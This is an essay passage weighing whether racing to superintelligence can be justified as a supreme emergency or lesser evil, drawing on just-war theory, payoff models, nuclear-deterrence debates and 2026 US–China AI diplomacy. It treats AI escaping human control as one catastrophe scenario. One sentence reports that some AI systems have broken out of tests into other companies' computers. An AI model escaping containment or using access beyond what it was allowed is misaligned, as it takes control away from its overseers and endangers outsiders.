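Defenders of racing can reply that closeness in time is the wrong test, and in principle they are right. If an asteroid were going to hit the Earth in ten years and a rocket could deflect it only this year, nobody would wait. Walzer requires the danger to be close because a distant one usually leaves time for other means, so the requirement loses its point when there is demonstrably no such time. But astronomers can calculate the asteroid's path and the last useful launch date, while nobody can say when the last chance to prevent a rival's dominance in AI will come, or whether there will be a single last chance.

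The atomic scientists had a similar problem. They acted on a fear, years before any bomb could exist, and Walzer doesn't blame them. Einstein later said he would never have lifted a finger had he known the Germans would fail. At that stage, their fear justified research, which killed no one, in a war against a government that was already murdering people.

Sincere belief doesn't show that the conditions are met either. When Churchill wanted to violate Norway's neutrality, the British greatly overestimated what cutting off Germany's ore would achieve. Their estimates were honest, and Hitler made the same mistake, telling a general that without Swedish ore Germany would soon be waging war with wooden sticks. Washington and Beijing could likewise agree that whoever wins the AI race wins everything, and both be wrong.

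### Could AI give anyone a decisive advantage?

A large enough lead in AI might well be decisive against a country without nuclear weapons. To defeat the United States, China or Russia, the leading country would also have to prevent nuclear retaliation against its own cities. Most of the dispute is about whether AI could remove a country's second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack.

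Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks a large AI lead could undermine nuclear deterrence. Military planners have long considered a first strike that would cripple the enemy's nuclear forces and end a war within hours of starting it. Such a strike has looked suicidal because some of the enemy's weapons would survive and could be used to retaliate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, like Aschenbrenner, suspect that superintelligence could change that.

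The most detailed reply comes from Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. They see three ways to defeat a second strike: destroying all the rival's weapons at once, cutting the communications that carry the order to fire, or shooting down the missiles that survive.

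Submarines are the main obstacle to the first. Seawater blocks radar, so navies depend on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites, but the attacker would have to find every boat at the same moment, because one missed boat might carry as many as 200 warheads. The defender could also play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers as decoys. Thomas Stefanick, whose analysis Winter-Levy cites, expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least the next 20 years.

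Missiles on trucks seem easier to find, since AI is good at sorting through satellite images. But their owners can hang netting over roads, build decoys, and move the missiles at night or under cloud. These measures are cheap and don't require advanced AI.

A missile defence has about half an hour to stop hundreds of warheads travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, mixed with decoys that cost less than the interceptors. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop an attack by North Korea, but not one by Russia. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb delivered in other ways, such as by Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo or by smuggling it into a port.

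The two of them are least sure about cyberattacks on command systems, where AI is already changing what attackers can do. Even a cyberattack that cut off the leadership may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister for use if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system to launch automatically if its leaders were dead. An attacker also couldn't rehearse the attack. Lalwani imagines someone telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty, and asks whether the president would believe it.

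Fearon's own case for countermeasures appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection Perry World House published with RAND. Not all the contributors opposed racing. Sarah Kreps argues that faster development of AGI could make relations between the powers more stable. Coates, whose definition of a decisive advantage Patell and Guest adopt, concludes that powerful AI alone would probably not confer one, because the attacker would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level and too many technical conditions would have to hold at once.

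These arguments are more convincing if change is gradual. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very fast takeoff could change the situation, because countermeasures need time. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, people cannot now conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat that is hard to conceive of, as viruses once were, is not necessarily improbable. They think people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them.

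The possibility that AI will bring powers nobody can describe is a good reason for humility and research, but a poor basis for overriding anyone's rights. A leader in a supreme emergency needs evidence of the danger, and nobody can have evidence about such powers.

If AI does threaten nuclear deterrents, the American one is probably among the last it would defeat. American submarines reach the open ocean directly from two coasts, while Russian and Chinese submarines generally stay closer to home. During parts of the Cold War, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier and had to pass through narrow gaps. China and Russia also rely on mobile launchers, which the United States does not have. China may therefore have a better claim than the United States to be facing an emergency.

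Nuclear weapons don't protect against every threat. Patell and Guest mention influence operations and devastating cyberattacks, and a rival might subvert a country so slowly that no single step would justify a nuclear reply. Most countries have no nuclear weapons. But Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, seem right that if deterrence holds, the winner of the race will not rule the world.

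Walzer declined to put a number on how likely the danger must be, but he thought the bombing was more justifiable the more certain a German victory seemed without it. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a one-in-three chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage over a nuclear power, a one-in-three chance that China would get it first if the United States did not race, and an even chance that China would use it to massacre or enslave. The catastrophe then has a probability of about one in eighteen. That risk would justify a great deal of spending and effort, but it is much smaller than the one Britain faced in 1940, when defeat seemed close and the character of the victor was in no doubt.

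### Would racing be the last resort, and would it work?

If the fear is that a rival's AI would disable the American deterrent, the obvious response is to make the deterrent harder to disable. The United States could do this without China's consent, so the usual objection that Beijing would cheat doesn't apply. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a similar proposal in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War, and they regard an all-out race as a serious security risk in itself.

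A government that pleads necessity has to show that it tried the measures that wrong nobody. Resilience measures are among these and are available now, so the government has to try them even though they may fail in a real intelligence explosion, as an advocate of racing could argue.

Racing must also have a good chance of averting the danger. The argument for racing depends on a sudden takeoff, because in a slow one rivals can adapt and deterrence probably survives. But a sudden takeoff would also give developers the least time to check that they still controlled their systems, and a rival the strongest reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a nuclear power would go to war over a programme that looked harmless. They think it might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the other side's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

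Governments would also struggle to judge who is ahead. They can count planes and missiles, but AI capability is hard to measure, so each side might think it was winning. A rival could also act on the mere belief that a decisive advantage is coming. Patell and Guest warn that such a belief could tempt adversaries into preventive conflict, or into more reckless AI development to keep up. Racing could still succeed, but the conditions of danger and success are hard to meet together, because the situations in which a rival's victory would be most terrible are also those in which trying to win is most likely to end badly.

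### Walzer's permanent emergency

Nuclear deterrence is the closest case to the AI race in Walzer's work, because it involves a weapon that states build but hope never to use. Deterrence in his time relied on a readiness to kill millions of people in cities, and he thought this threat was immoral. In his view, a government that deterred murder by threatening to kill murderers' families would be acting repugnantly even if it never killed anyone.

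Walzer accepted deterrence all the same. He argued that a country without a nuclear bomb has no defence against an enemy that has one, whereas in ordinary war the side that keeps the rules suffers only a partial disadvantage. Mutual disarmament would be better, but both states must agree to it, while either can adopt deterrence alone, and deterrence was also bloodless. The theologian Paul Ramsey had compared it to stopping reckless driving by tying a baby to the front of every car. Walzer replied that the hostages of deterrence lead normal lives, and that most of them hardly notice the threat. He wrote that supreme emergency "has become a permanent condition", and that threatening evil was a way of coping with it.

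Walzer thought the emergency that excused the nuclear threat could not excuse carrying it out, because destroying the enemy's cities after deterrence had failed would save nobody. He also rejected limited nuclear war, because even strikes on military targets would kill far too many civilians and would very likely escalate. Ramsey had hoped to make deterrence moral by threatening only military targets and relying on the civilian deaths that would follow to deter the enemy. Walzer answered that a state whose strategy depends on those deaths must accept responsibility for them.

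Walzer's argument does not extend to a government that plans to build a dominant AI system so that nobody can dominate it, and then leave the power unused. He was defending a capability that both sides could have at once, so that neither was alone at the other's mercy. A decisive strategic advantage belongs to one state and puts every other state in the position he called intolerable for "any nation". His reasoning would support building enough AI to keep a deterrent working and to match a rival's defences, but not a monopoly.

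Leaving the power unused would not make it harmless either. Ramsey argued that merely possessing the bomb was an implicit threat, so nobody had to state one. Walzer replied that people are "responsible for the threats they live by", even unspoken ones. And the leading advocates of racing don't intend to leave the power unused. Aschenbrenner wants the winner to enforce safety rules on everyone else.

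It is also harder to claim that deterrence with AI would be bloodless. Barring accidents, a warhead in a silo does nothing until someone launches it. Developers of advanced AI run their systems constantly, and some of those systems have already broken out of tests and into other companies' computers, so building them is itself dangerous to outsiders. In *Just and Unjust Proliferation*, Bass takes supreme emergency seriously as one of the reasons states might give for acquiring nuclear weapons, finds most of the usual reasons badly flawed, and proposes a stringent standard for acquisition. A similar approach seems right for dominant AI, with building it requiring a separate justification from using it.

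### An emergency that never ends

An obvious objection is that a permanent condition is not an emergency. Lund can defend the exemption because it is so tightly limited, but an exemption that applies every day replaces the rule. Hendrickson observes in *In Defense of Realism* that when Walzer wrote, deterrence seemed likely to last indefinitely.

Part of this objection is mistaken. A danger can last for decades and still be grave, and it would be odd if people lost the right to protect themselves merely because the threat persisted. But the wrong that the danger excuses has to stay limited. The threat of nuclear retaliation was horrible, but it killed nobody. Walzer never offered a permanent permission to bomb cities, which would be monstrous.

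Walzer also attached a duty to the permission. Supreme emergency "is never a stable position", he wrote, and states must seize opportunities to escape it, even at some risk to themselves. The history since then is not encouraging, because although the total number of warheads has fallen a long way, nine states now have them. Sagan, in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that the United States should rely on threats to military forces and leaders, never target civilians, and use conventional weapons wherever they would be enough. If he is right, the threat to civilians that Walzer thought necessary is no longer necessary, and may no longer be excusable. Sagan opposes unilateral disarmament, but points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges its members to work towards disarmament in good faith, which American leaders have not always done. He compares relying on deterrence to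 walking across thin ice, which has held so far but may not hold forever.

An AI emergency would be harder to end. The leader has to keep racing while the rival is close behind. It can't relax even if the rival falls far behind, because the rival could still catch up through theft or a breakthrough. Winning wouldn't end the emergency either, because the winner would have to keep preventing every other country from building a similar system. At each stage, the government could use the same argument to claim the same exemption.

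A government that claims an emergency over AI should therefore be able to say what would end it. Verified limits on both sides' most powerful systems would be one answer, because such limits are possible. But a government that gave this answer would be admitting that the emergency could end without its winning the race.

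## Could racing still be the lesser evil?

A government that cannot prove a supreme emergency may still be able to defend racing as the lesser evil. It can admit that racing wrongs some people and claim that holding back would lead to something much worse. This justification doesn't require the danger to be close. For example, a state might flood a valley against the wishes of the families who live there because its engineers expect the nearest city to run out of water in twenty years. The drought is too far off to be an emergency, but the state may still be right if the drought would be far worse than the loss of the valley and there is no gentler way to get the water.

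The lesser-evil argument fits the case for racing better than supreme emergency does, since the danger may be years away. But it requires the government to compare all its options and count the harm that racing itself may do.

### How much worse must the alternative be?

The legal philosopher Michael Moore defended threshold deontology in "Torture and the Balance of Evils" (1989). He thinks it is wrong to torture one innocent person to save two others from torture, but that the prohibition would no longer hold if the alternative were the destruction of a whole city.

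Larry Alexander, another American legal philosopher, objected in "Deontology at the Threshold" (2000) that any such threshold is arbitrary. If it lies at a thousand lives, its defenders have to explain why it isn't 900 or 2,000. A threshold also gives strange results just below it. Suppose 999 people are in danger, and killing one innocent person would save them. The rule forbids the killing, but pushing one more person into danger would make it permissible.

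Moore compares the threshold to a heap of stones. Nobody can say exactly how many stones make a heap, but heaps exist, and two stones aren't a heap. This is a fair answer to the charge that the threshold is arbitrary. It also somewhat weakens Alexander's puzzle, because if the threshold is vague, no single extra person moves a case across it.

In Moore's cases, the wrong is small beside the disaster it would prevent. But a race to superintelligence might cause a nuclear war or leave machines in control of the world, and either could be as bad as a rival's victory. So an advocate of racing can't just show that a Chinese victory would pass some very high threshold, because the harm done by racing might pass it too. The advocate also has to show that racing would prevent much more harm than it would cause, after allowing for how likely each harm is.

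### Bystanders

The American philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Killing in War* (2009), distinguishes harming people who are liable to harm from harming people who are not. An attacker may be liable, meaning he has lost his right against defensive force through his own conduct. A bystander keeps her rights, so harming her needs a lesser-evil justification, which requires far more good to be at stake. It can be proportionate to kill an attacker to save one life, but not to kill a bystander for the same purpose.

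The philosopher Helen Frowe, in *Defensive Killing* (2014), also holds that people may not kill bystanders to save themselves. In a later paper, "Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming" (2018), she argues that someone who has a lesser-evil justification is usually required to act on it, unless doing so would demand a great sacrifice from them. If she is right, a government would usually have to choose the lesser evil, whether that was racing or pursuing a treaty.

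Nearly everyone whom an AI race endangers is a bystander in McMahan's sense. A Chinese officer planning to use superintelligence for conquest might be liable to be harmed, but a farmer in Indonesia is not. However, racing endangers the farmer only as a side effect, so many philosophers would accept a smaller ratio of good to harm for racing than for bombing a city. They would still expect the good to be clearly larger than the harm.

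Michael Ignatieff's *The Lesser Evil* (2004) tries to turn such reasoning into advice for governments fighting terrorism. He asks whether a measure violates human dignity, as torture does, and whether it is really necessary to depart from ordinary legal standards. In his view, the measure should also make citizens safer in the long run, and the government should have tried less coercive measures first. Courts, legislators and the press should be able to challenge it openly, and the government should respect its international commitments and the opinions of other nations.

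Ignatieff designed these tests for arrests and surveillance, and not all of them fit a technology programme. Racing can be the lesser evil only if it makes people safer. The other tests that matter most here are whether the government has tried gentler measures and whether it is meeting its obligations to other nations.

### Would racing make anyone safer?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that racing is a mistake even if its advocates' main assumptions are true. Suppose that superintelligence would let its first owner defeat any army, and that governments know this. China would then see an American project nearing completion as a threat to its survival. It might attack the project with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, hoping to keep the war limited.

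Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of Chinese attack. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no need to race it. The United States might keep the project secret, which is hard with enormous data centres. Or China might expect to win, in which case the race would be so close that neither side would have time for safety. Spying is also a problem, because if China can steal the American system, the United States loses its lead, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

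Katzke and Futerman also think a sudden takeoff would make the technology harder to control. Even if the United States kept control, a few officials or executives would hold a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well.

This is a good argument against someone who is sure that the winner takes everything. It is weaker against someone who sees a moderate chance of that and thinks American nuclear weapons would deter Beijing from attacking. That person also has less reason to race, but could still think racing is better on balance.

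Katzke and Futerman think that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while if only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival will do the same is above one in nine, so even imperfect inspections would be good enough. But the threshold is this low mainly because mutual restraint is worth 10. If it were worth only 3, the chance would have to be above one in two.

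Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a similar conclusion from less extreme assumptions. They list five kinds of catastrophe that a race makes more likely. AI systems could escape control, whoever controls them could misuse them, or a rival could start a preventive war. A series of smaller shocks could add up to a collapse, or people could gradually hand over decisions to machines until they no longer governed themselves. Aligning AI, which means getting it to act as its designers intend, would remove only the danger of escape. Preventing the others requires laws, treaties and stable institutions, which take time to build.

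They start from the payoffs they think advocates of racing have in mind:

- If neither side races, each gets 3.
- If both race, each gets 2.
- If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whether or not the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reduce the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because of the catastrophes, and the lone racer's payoff to 3 because a small lead may not bring dominance and theft or sabotage could erase a large one.

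They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is strictly true, because a state that races alone now does no better than it would under mutual restraint. But a state whose rival races still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. On these payoffs racing is never worse than restraint and is sometimes better, so a cautious state would race. Their conclusion therefore depends on a further claim, that a state can make its rival less likely to race by holding back, offering cooperation and perhaps threatening sabotage. This seems plausible, but payoff tables can't establish it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

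Aschenbrenner hopes that the leading nation would use part of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that it would do so only if it wanted to, and in their view the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. They also think that racing could provoke China into a contest it has not clearly joined.

### A model of a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a ban on developing superintelligence would serve a country's own interests. In their model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. If the first state to develop superintelligence raced, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both equally, but no such risk if it paused. A state's chance of winning depends on how far ahead it is and how uncertain the technology is, and it improves if the state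 races while the other pauses.

The outcome depends mainly on how bad a loss of control would be compared with how good it would be to win safely. Suppose the two sides are exactly level, the winner takes everything and the technology is fairly predictable. The model's formulas then imply that both states will race if a loss of control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. If the ratio is 1.6 or more, each state will pause if it expects the other to pause. A state will pause even though its rival races only if the ratio is about 8.9 or more.

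Roussel and colleagues call the range between these figures the world of Trust, because each side wants a pause but fears being the only one to keep it. When one side is well ahead, they also find a world of Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

The model is useful mainly for showing what a moratorium depends on. Its risk figure comes from surveys of AI researchers, many of whom say they are very uncertain, and its assumption that pausing removes the risk entirely is generous. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a real race would unfold over time and might draw in more countries, and that governments are not unified decision-makers. They also note that states have options between racing and pausing, such as continuing with more attention to safety. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute,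 which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Leonard Dung is an author of three of these four papers against racing, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### What if only one side stops?

Advocates of racing reply that the United States cannot stop the race by dropping out of it. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, as saying that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed to Alibaba, the Chinese company whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

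This reply is largely right about a one-sided halt. In an even race, Roussel and colleagues' own model recommends pausing alone only if losing control would be many times worse than winning would be good. An example from Katzke and Futerman supports the same conclusion. In it, the United States has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. If it doesn't, China has a 20% chance of building it, and China's success would be as bad for the United States as a loss of control. A state that cares only about its own survival will then build superintelligence, accepting a 10% risk to the whole human race.

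The physicist Arthur Compton, who worked on the atomic bomb, took the opposite view. Discussing the possibility that the first test would set fire to the atmosphere, he said he would rather accept Nazi slavery than risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Most people would probably consider extinction much worse than subjection, if not by as wide a margin as Compton did. But a real government has more options than the two facing Compton and the imaginary American government.

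### An example with invented numbers

The following numbers are made up to show how the comparison works, not to estimate how dangerous AI is. Suppose a loss of control counts as a harm of 100, a war as 60, and dominance by the rival as D, which is left open because people disagree so much about how bad it would be. An option's expected harm is the sum of each harm multiplied by its probability. If racing carries a 15% chance of a loss of control, a 5% chance of war and a 15% chance of rival dominance, its expected harm is 15 + 3 + 0.15D, or 18 + 0.15D.

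| Option | Loss of control | War | Rival dominance | Expected harm | If D is 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race now | 15% | 5% | 15% | 18 + 0.15D | 25.5 |
| Halt alone | 8% | 2% | 45% | 9.2 + 0.45D | 31.7 |
| Verified pact | 6% | 2% | 20% | 7.2 + 0.20D | 17.2 |
| Talks fail, race late | 15% | 5% | 25% | 18 + 0.25D | 30.5 |

A country that halts alone still faces an 8% chance of a loss of control, because its rival may lose control. A pact also carries some risk, since someone may cheat.

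If the only choice is between racing and halting alone, racing does less harm once D passes about 29, so someone who thinks Chinese dominance would be even a third as bad as losing control of AI should prefer racing. If a verified pact is also possible, racing does less harm only when D is above 216. Chinese dominance would then have to be more than twice as bad as a loss of control that might kill everyone, which hardly anyone believes. The dangers of racing are the same in both comparisons, and the threshold is higher in the second only because a pact is available.

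The comparison so far assumes that the option with the smaller expected harm is the right one, which a defender of bystanders' rights would not grant. Compared with halting alone, racing adds 8.8 to the expected harm from war and loss of control and reduces the expected harm of rival dominance by 0.30D. If D is 50, racing prevents 15 and adds 8.8, so it prevents less than twice the harm it does. If it had to prevent at least twice the harm it does, D would have to be at least 59, and if it had to prevent five times as much, at least 147. Under the five-times standard, racing would not be justified even over a one-sided halt, unless Chinese dominance would be worse than losing control of AI.

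However, a government can only try to negotiate a pact, and it may lose time if the talks fail. Suppose that failed talks mean racing late, with a 25% chance of rival dominance instead of 15%, and that D is 50. Successful talks would lower the expected harm from 25.5 to 17.2, but failed talks would raise it to 30.5, so trying is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 38%. If D is 100, the chance has to be above 63%, so people who fear Chinese dominance most have the strongest reason not to risk talks.

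Considering more options would change the answer again. Rendall and colleagues recommend AI safety research that a country could do by itself and share with its rivals, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union on locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If this cut the risk of losing control in a race from 15% to 10%, the expected harm of racing would fall to 20.5 when D is 50. That is better than racing now and worse than a pact, but it doesn't require rivals to agree to anything.

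### What does a racing state owe to everyone else?

The figure for D depends on whose harm it measures. Many Americans would count the loss of their country's leading position as part of the harm of a Chinese victory. But a lesser-evil justification also has to be acceptable from other people's point of view, and Indonesians have no particular reason to care which country leads.

Indonesians might prefer an American victory, but they would be at a foreign power's mercy either way. Suppose they count American dominance as a harm of 30 and Chinese dominance as 50. Suppose also that if the United States races instead of halting, the chance of Chinese dominance falls by 30 percentage points, as in the table, and the chance of American dominance rises by 20. Indonesians gain 15 from the first change, lose 6 from the second, and lose another 8.8 from the added risk of war and loss of control. Racing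 leaves them only 0.2 better off, while Americans, who don't mind American dominance, are better off by 6.2.

People routinely impose risks on others without asking, as drivers do to pedestrians. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance" (2003) that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Pedestrians, for instance, benefit from traffic when they ride buses and eat food delivered by lorry. The AI race does not clearly meet this criterion, because Indonesia, for example, imposes no comparable risk on the United States and has no guarantee of a share in the gains.

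A racing state could choose the option that is safer for outsiders when two options are about equally good for itself. It could tell other governments about accidents and near misses, and promise them a share of the benefits before the race is won, while they still have some bargaining power. Compensation afterwards is the usual remedy for people harmed by a justified act, but it is no use after the worst outcomes. Most importantly, the state could give other countries a say in the rules.

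None of this gives other countries a veto. If Indonesia could forbid the United States to develop AI, any country could forbid almost anything. But the less say outsiders have, the stronger the justification for racing needs to be.

### Is a pact available?

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which both describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Neither statement mentions limits or inspections. As Xi left, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said it led China by at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, and that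 a country in the lead doesn't open up to others.

Before the next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thought Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more room to approve such talks. But according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

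Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". SI, for superintelligence, is his name for AI. In the same speech he said AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that he has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China.

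His position on an agreement with China alone is less clear. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Xi said that the two countries should ensure that AI is always under human control. After the trip, Bessent said that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement mentioned this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

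Meanwhile the rivalry over chips got worse. On the day of the summit, an American rule took effect requiring licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese firms from using data centres there. Guo Shan, an economist at the consultancy Hutong Research, told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She said Beijing saw an internal fight in Washington and didn't know whom to talk to.

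So by 19 November, a verified pact like the one in the example was not on offer. The two governments had agreed to a way of reporting accidents and to further talks, which may reduce the risk of war a little but doesn't slow anyone down. An advocate of racing could reasonably put the chance of a real pact within a year or two well below 38%.

But the United States is one of the two governments that decide whether there will be a pact. A state that says it will block global rules, and then cites their absence as its reason for racing, has not shown that racing is the lesser evil, because it has itself made the better option less likely. China deserves some of the blame too, since Xi's statements about human control include no commitment that anyone can check.

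The 38% threshold also depends on the assumption that the United States would lose a great deal of time if talks failed. If Trump is right about the size of the American lead, it would lose less. If failure raised the chance of Chinese dominance only from 15% to 18%, talks would be worth trying above a 15% chance of success. American leaders therefore have less excuse for not making an offer the more confident they are that they are ahead. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December. A proposal there to let each side inspect the other's largest training projects would test whether Beijing means what it says about human control.

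## May a state act against a threat that has not yet arrived?

American and Chinese fears of each other's superintelligence concern something that does not exist yet. Lawyers and philosophers have argued for centuries about whether a state may use force against a danger of that kind. Their answers bear on both the decision to race and the decision to attack a state that is racing, because the same fear may lead to either.

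Pre-emption means using force against an attack that is about to happen. Preventive war means using force now against a threat that may arise later, usually because a rival is growing stronger. Governments that start preventive wars tend to call them pre-emptive, since most international lawyers think preventive war is illegal. The United Nations Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about whether this wording permits even a pre-emptive strike.

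### How close must the attack be?

The best-known legal standard comes from a British raid on the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that had been supplying Canadian rebels. In December 1837 a British force crossed the Niagara River from Canada, seized the boat, set it on fire and sent it drifting towards the falls. At least one American died. Britain claimed self-defence. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, answered in 1841 that Britain would have to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The British envoy accepted this standard a year later and said the raid had met it, which is doubtful, because the boat was moored at a dock when the raiders arrived.

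Webster's formula, read literally, rules out nearly every first strike, since a government with time to plan one has time to deliberate. Walzer thinks the formula is too narrow. In *Just and Unjust Wars* he would let a state strike first if its enemy has shown an intent to injure it, the enemy's active preparations make that intent a real danger, and waiting would greatly increase the risk.

Walzer's example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967, after Egypt had closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping and massed troops in the Sinai. Geo News' *Just war and imperial prerogative* (2026) calls this the paradigm of legitimate pre-emption, a strike on an enemy that was about to attack. But Walzer himself thinks the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, probably did not mean to start a war and would have been satisfied to keep the straits closed and his army on the border. He still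 defends the Israeli strike because Israel had good reason to be afraid and could not keep its reservists under arms indefinitely.

Walzer requires a particular enemy doing particular things, but not certainty that an attack is coming. He doesn't think boasts and hostile speeches are enough, and he excludes the ordinary build-up of an arms race unless it breaks a limit the rivals have agreed on, formally or tacitly. Excluding ordinary build-ups matters a good deal for AI.

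### Gentili, Grotius and Vattel

Alberico Gentili, an Italian jurist who taught at Oxford, thought states should act early. He wrote in 1598 that only a fool waits to be struck, and that it is better to stop a power while it is growing than to look for a remedy later. He had Spain and the Ottoman Empire in mind. But he required a just cause for fear, and said that mere suspicion was not enough.

In 1625 the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius argued that the mere possibility of being attacked gives no one a right to attack. He thought such a right contrary to all fairness. Before attacking, a state had to be morally certain that its neighbour had both the power and the intention to harm it. Grotius said that human life never offers complete security, and that people should rely on providence and harmless precautions against uncertain fears.

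Emer de Vattel, a Swiss diplomat writing in 1758, took a position between them. He held that a neighbour's growing strength did not by itself justify war. But if a growing power had already shown injustice, greed or a wish to rule others, its neighbours could demand guarantees, and they could use force if it refused. He preferred that weaker states protect themselves by forming alliances.

Vattel's view is attractive because it considers a rival's conduct as well as its power, and requires the frightened state to ask for guarantees before it fights. But it gives that state wide discretion. Most great powers have behaved badly enough at some point for a neighbour to cite their record, and a state can ask for guarantees it knows the other side will refuse.

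### Why many philosophers reject preventive war

The American philosopher David Luban wrote "Preventive War" (2004) after the Bush administration claimed a right to act against emerging threats. He asked what would happen if every state had that right. Any two armed rivals could then lawfully go to war, since each could cite the other's growing forces. Each would also have more reason to strike first, knowing that the other was permitted to do so. Luban allowed a narrow exception for war against states with a militarist ideology, a violent record and a growing ability to do harm. His argument still counts heavily against a general rule permitting preventive war, because other governments would follow the rule too.

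McMahan raised a different difficulty in "Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent" (2006). In a preventive war, the soldiers on the other side may have attacked nobody and received no order to attack, which makes them look more like bystanders than attackers. McMahan did not conclude that prevention is always wrong, partly because people who join an army that is likely to fight unjustly may bear some responsibility for the threat it poses. But a preventive attack will often need the more demanding lesser-evil justification, and nearly always will if it kills civilians.

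The philosopher David Rodin argued in "The Problem with Prevention" (2007) that neither self-defence nor an appeal to good consequences can justify preventive war. Self-defence doesn't apply because the target has not yet begun to do wrong. The appeal to consequences fails because nobody can predict the long-run effects of a war well enough to justify starting one.

Defenders of prevention usually cite Hitler's 1936 move of troops into the Rhineland, when French action might have saved tens of millions of lives. The case is a strong example of the danger of waiting, but it does little to justify preventive war, because Germany was openly breaking treaties that had demilitarised the region. France could have acted to enforce those treaties without predicting what Hitler would do later.

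### Iran, 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Metro Vaartha's *ഇറാൻ ആണവപദ്ധതിയിൽ ആശങ്കയുമായി യുഎൻ*. A weapon needs about 90%, and the 2015 nuclear agreement, which Trump left in 2018, had allowed 3.67%. Iran denied that it wanted a bomb. On 12 June it also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Mediafax's *Mister în jurul unei instalații nucleare din Iran* reports that inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June but never got there because Israel began bombing that day. The United States joined in before a ceasefire ended the fighting after twelve days.

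On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, in the middle of negotiations. They killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and began a war that has not ended. American and Israeli officials called the attack pre-emptive but gave several incompatible reasons. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Israel was going to attack anyway and that Iran would then have hit American bases. Trump denied this and said he thought Iran had been going to attack first. Other stated aims included destroying Iran's missiles, keeping it from getting a nuclear weapon and changing its government.

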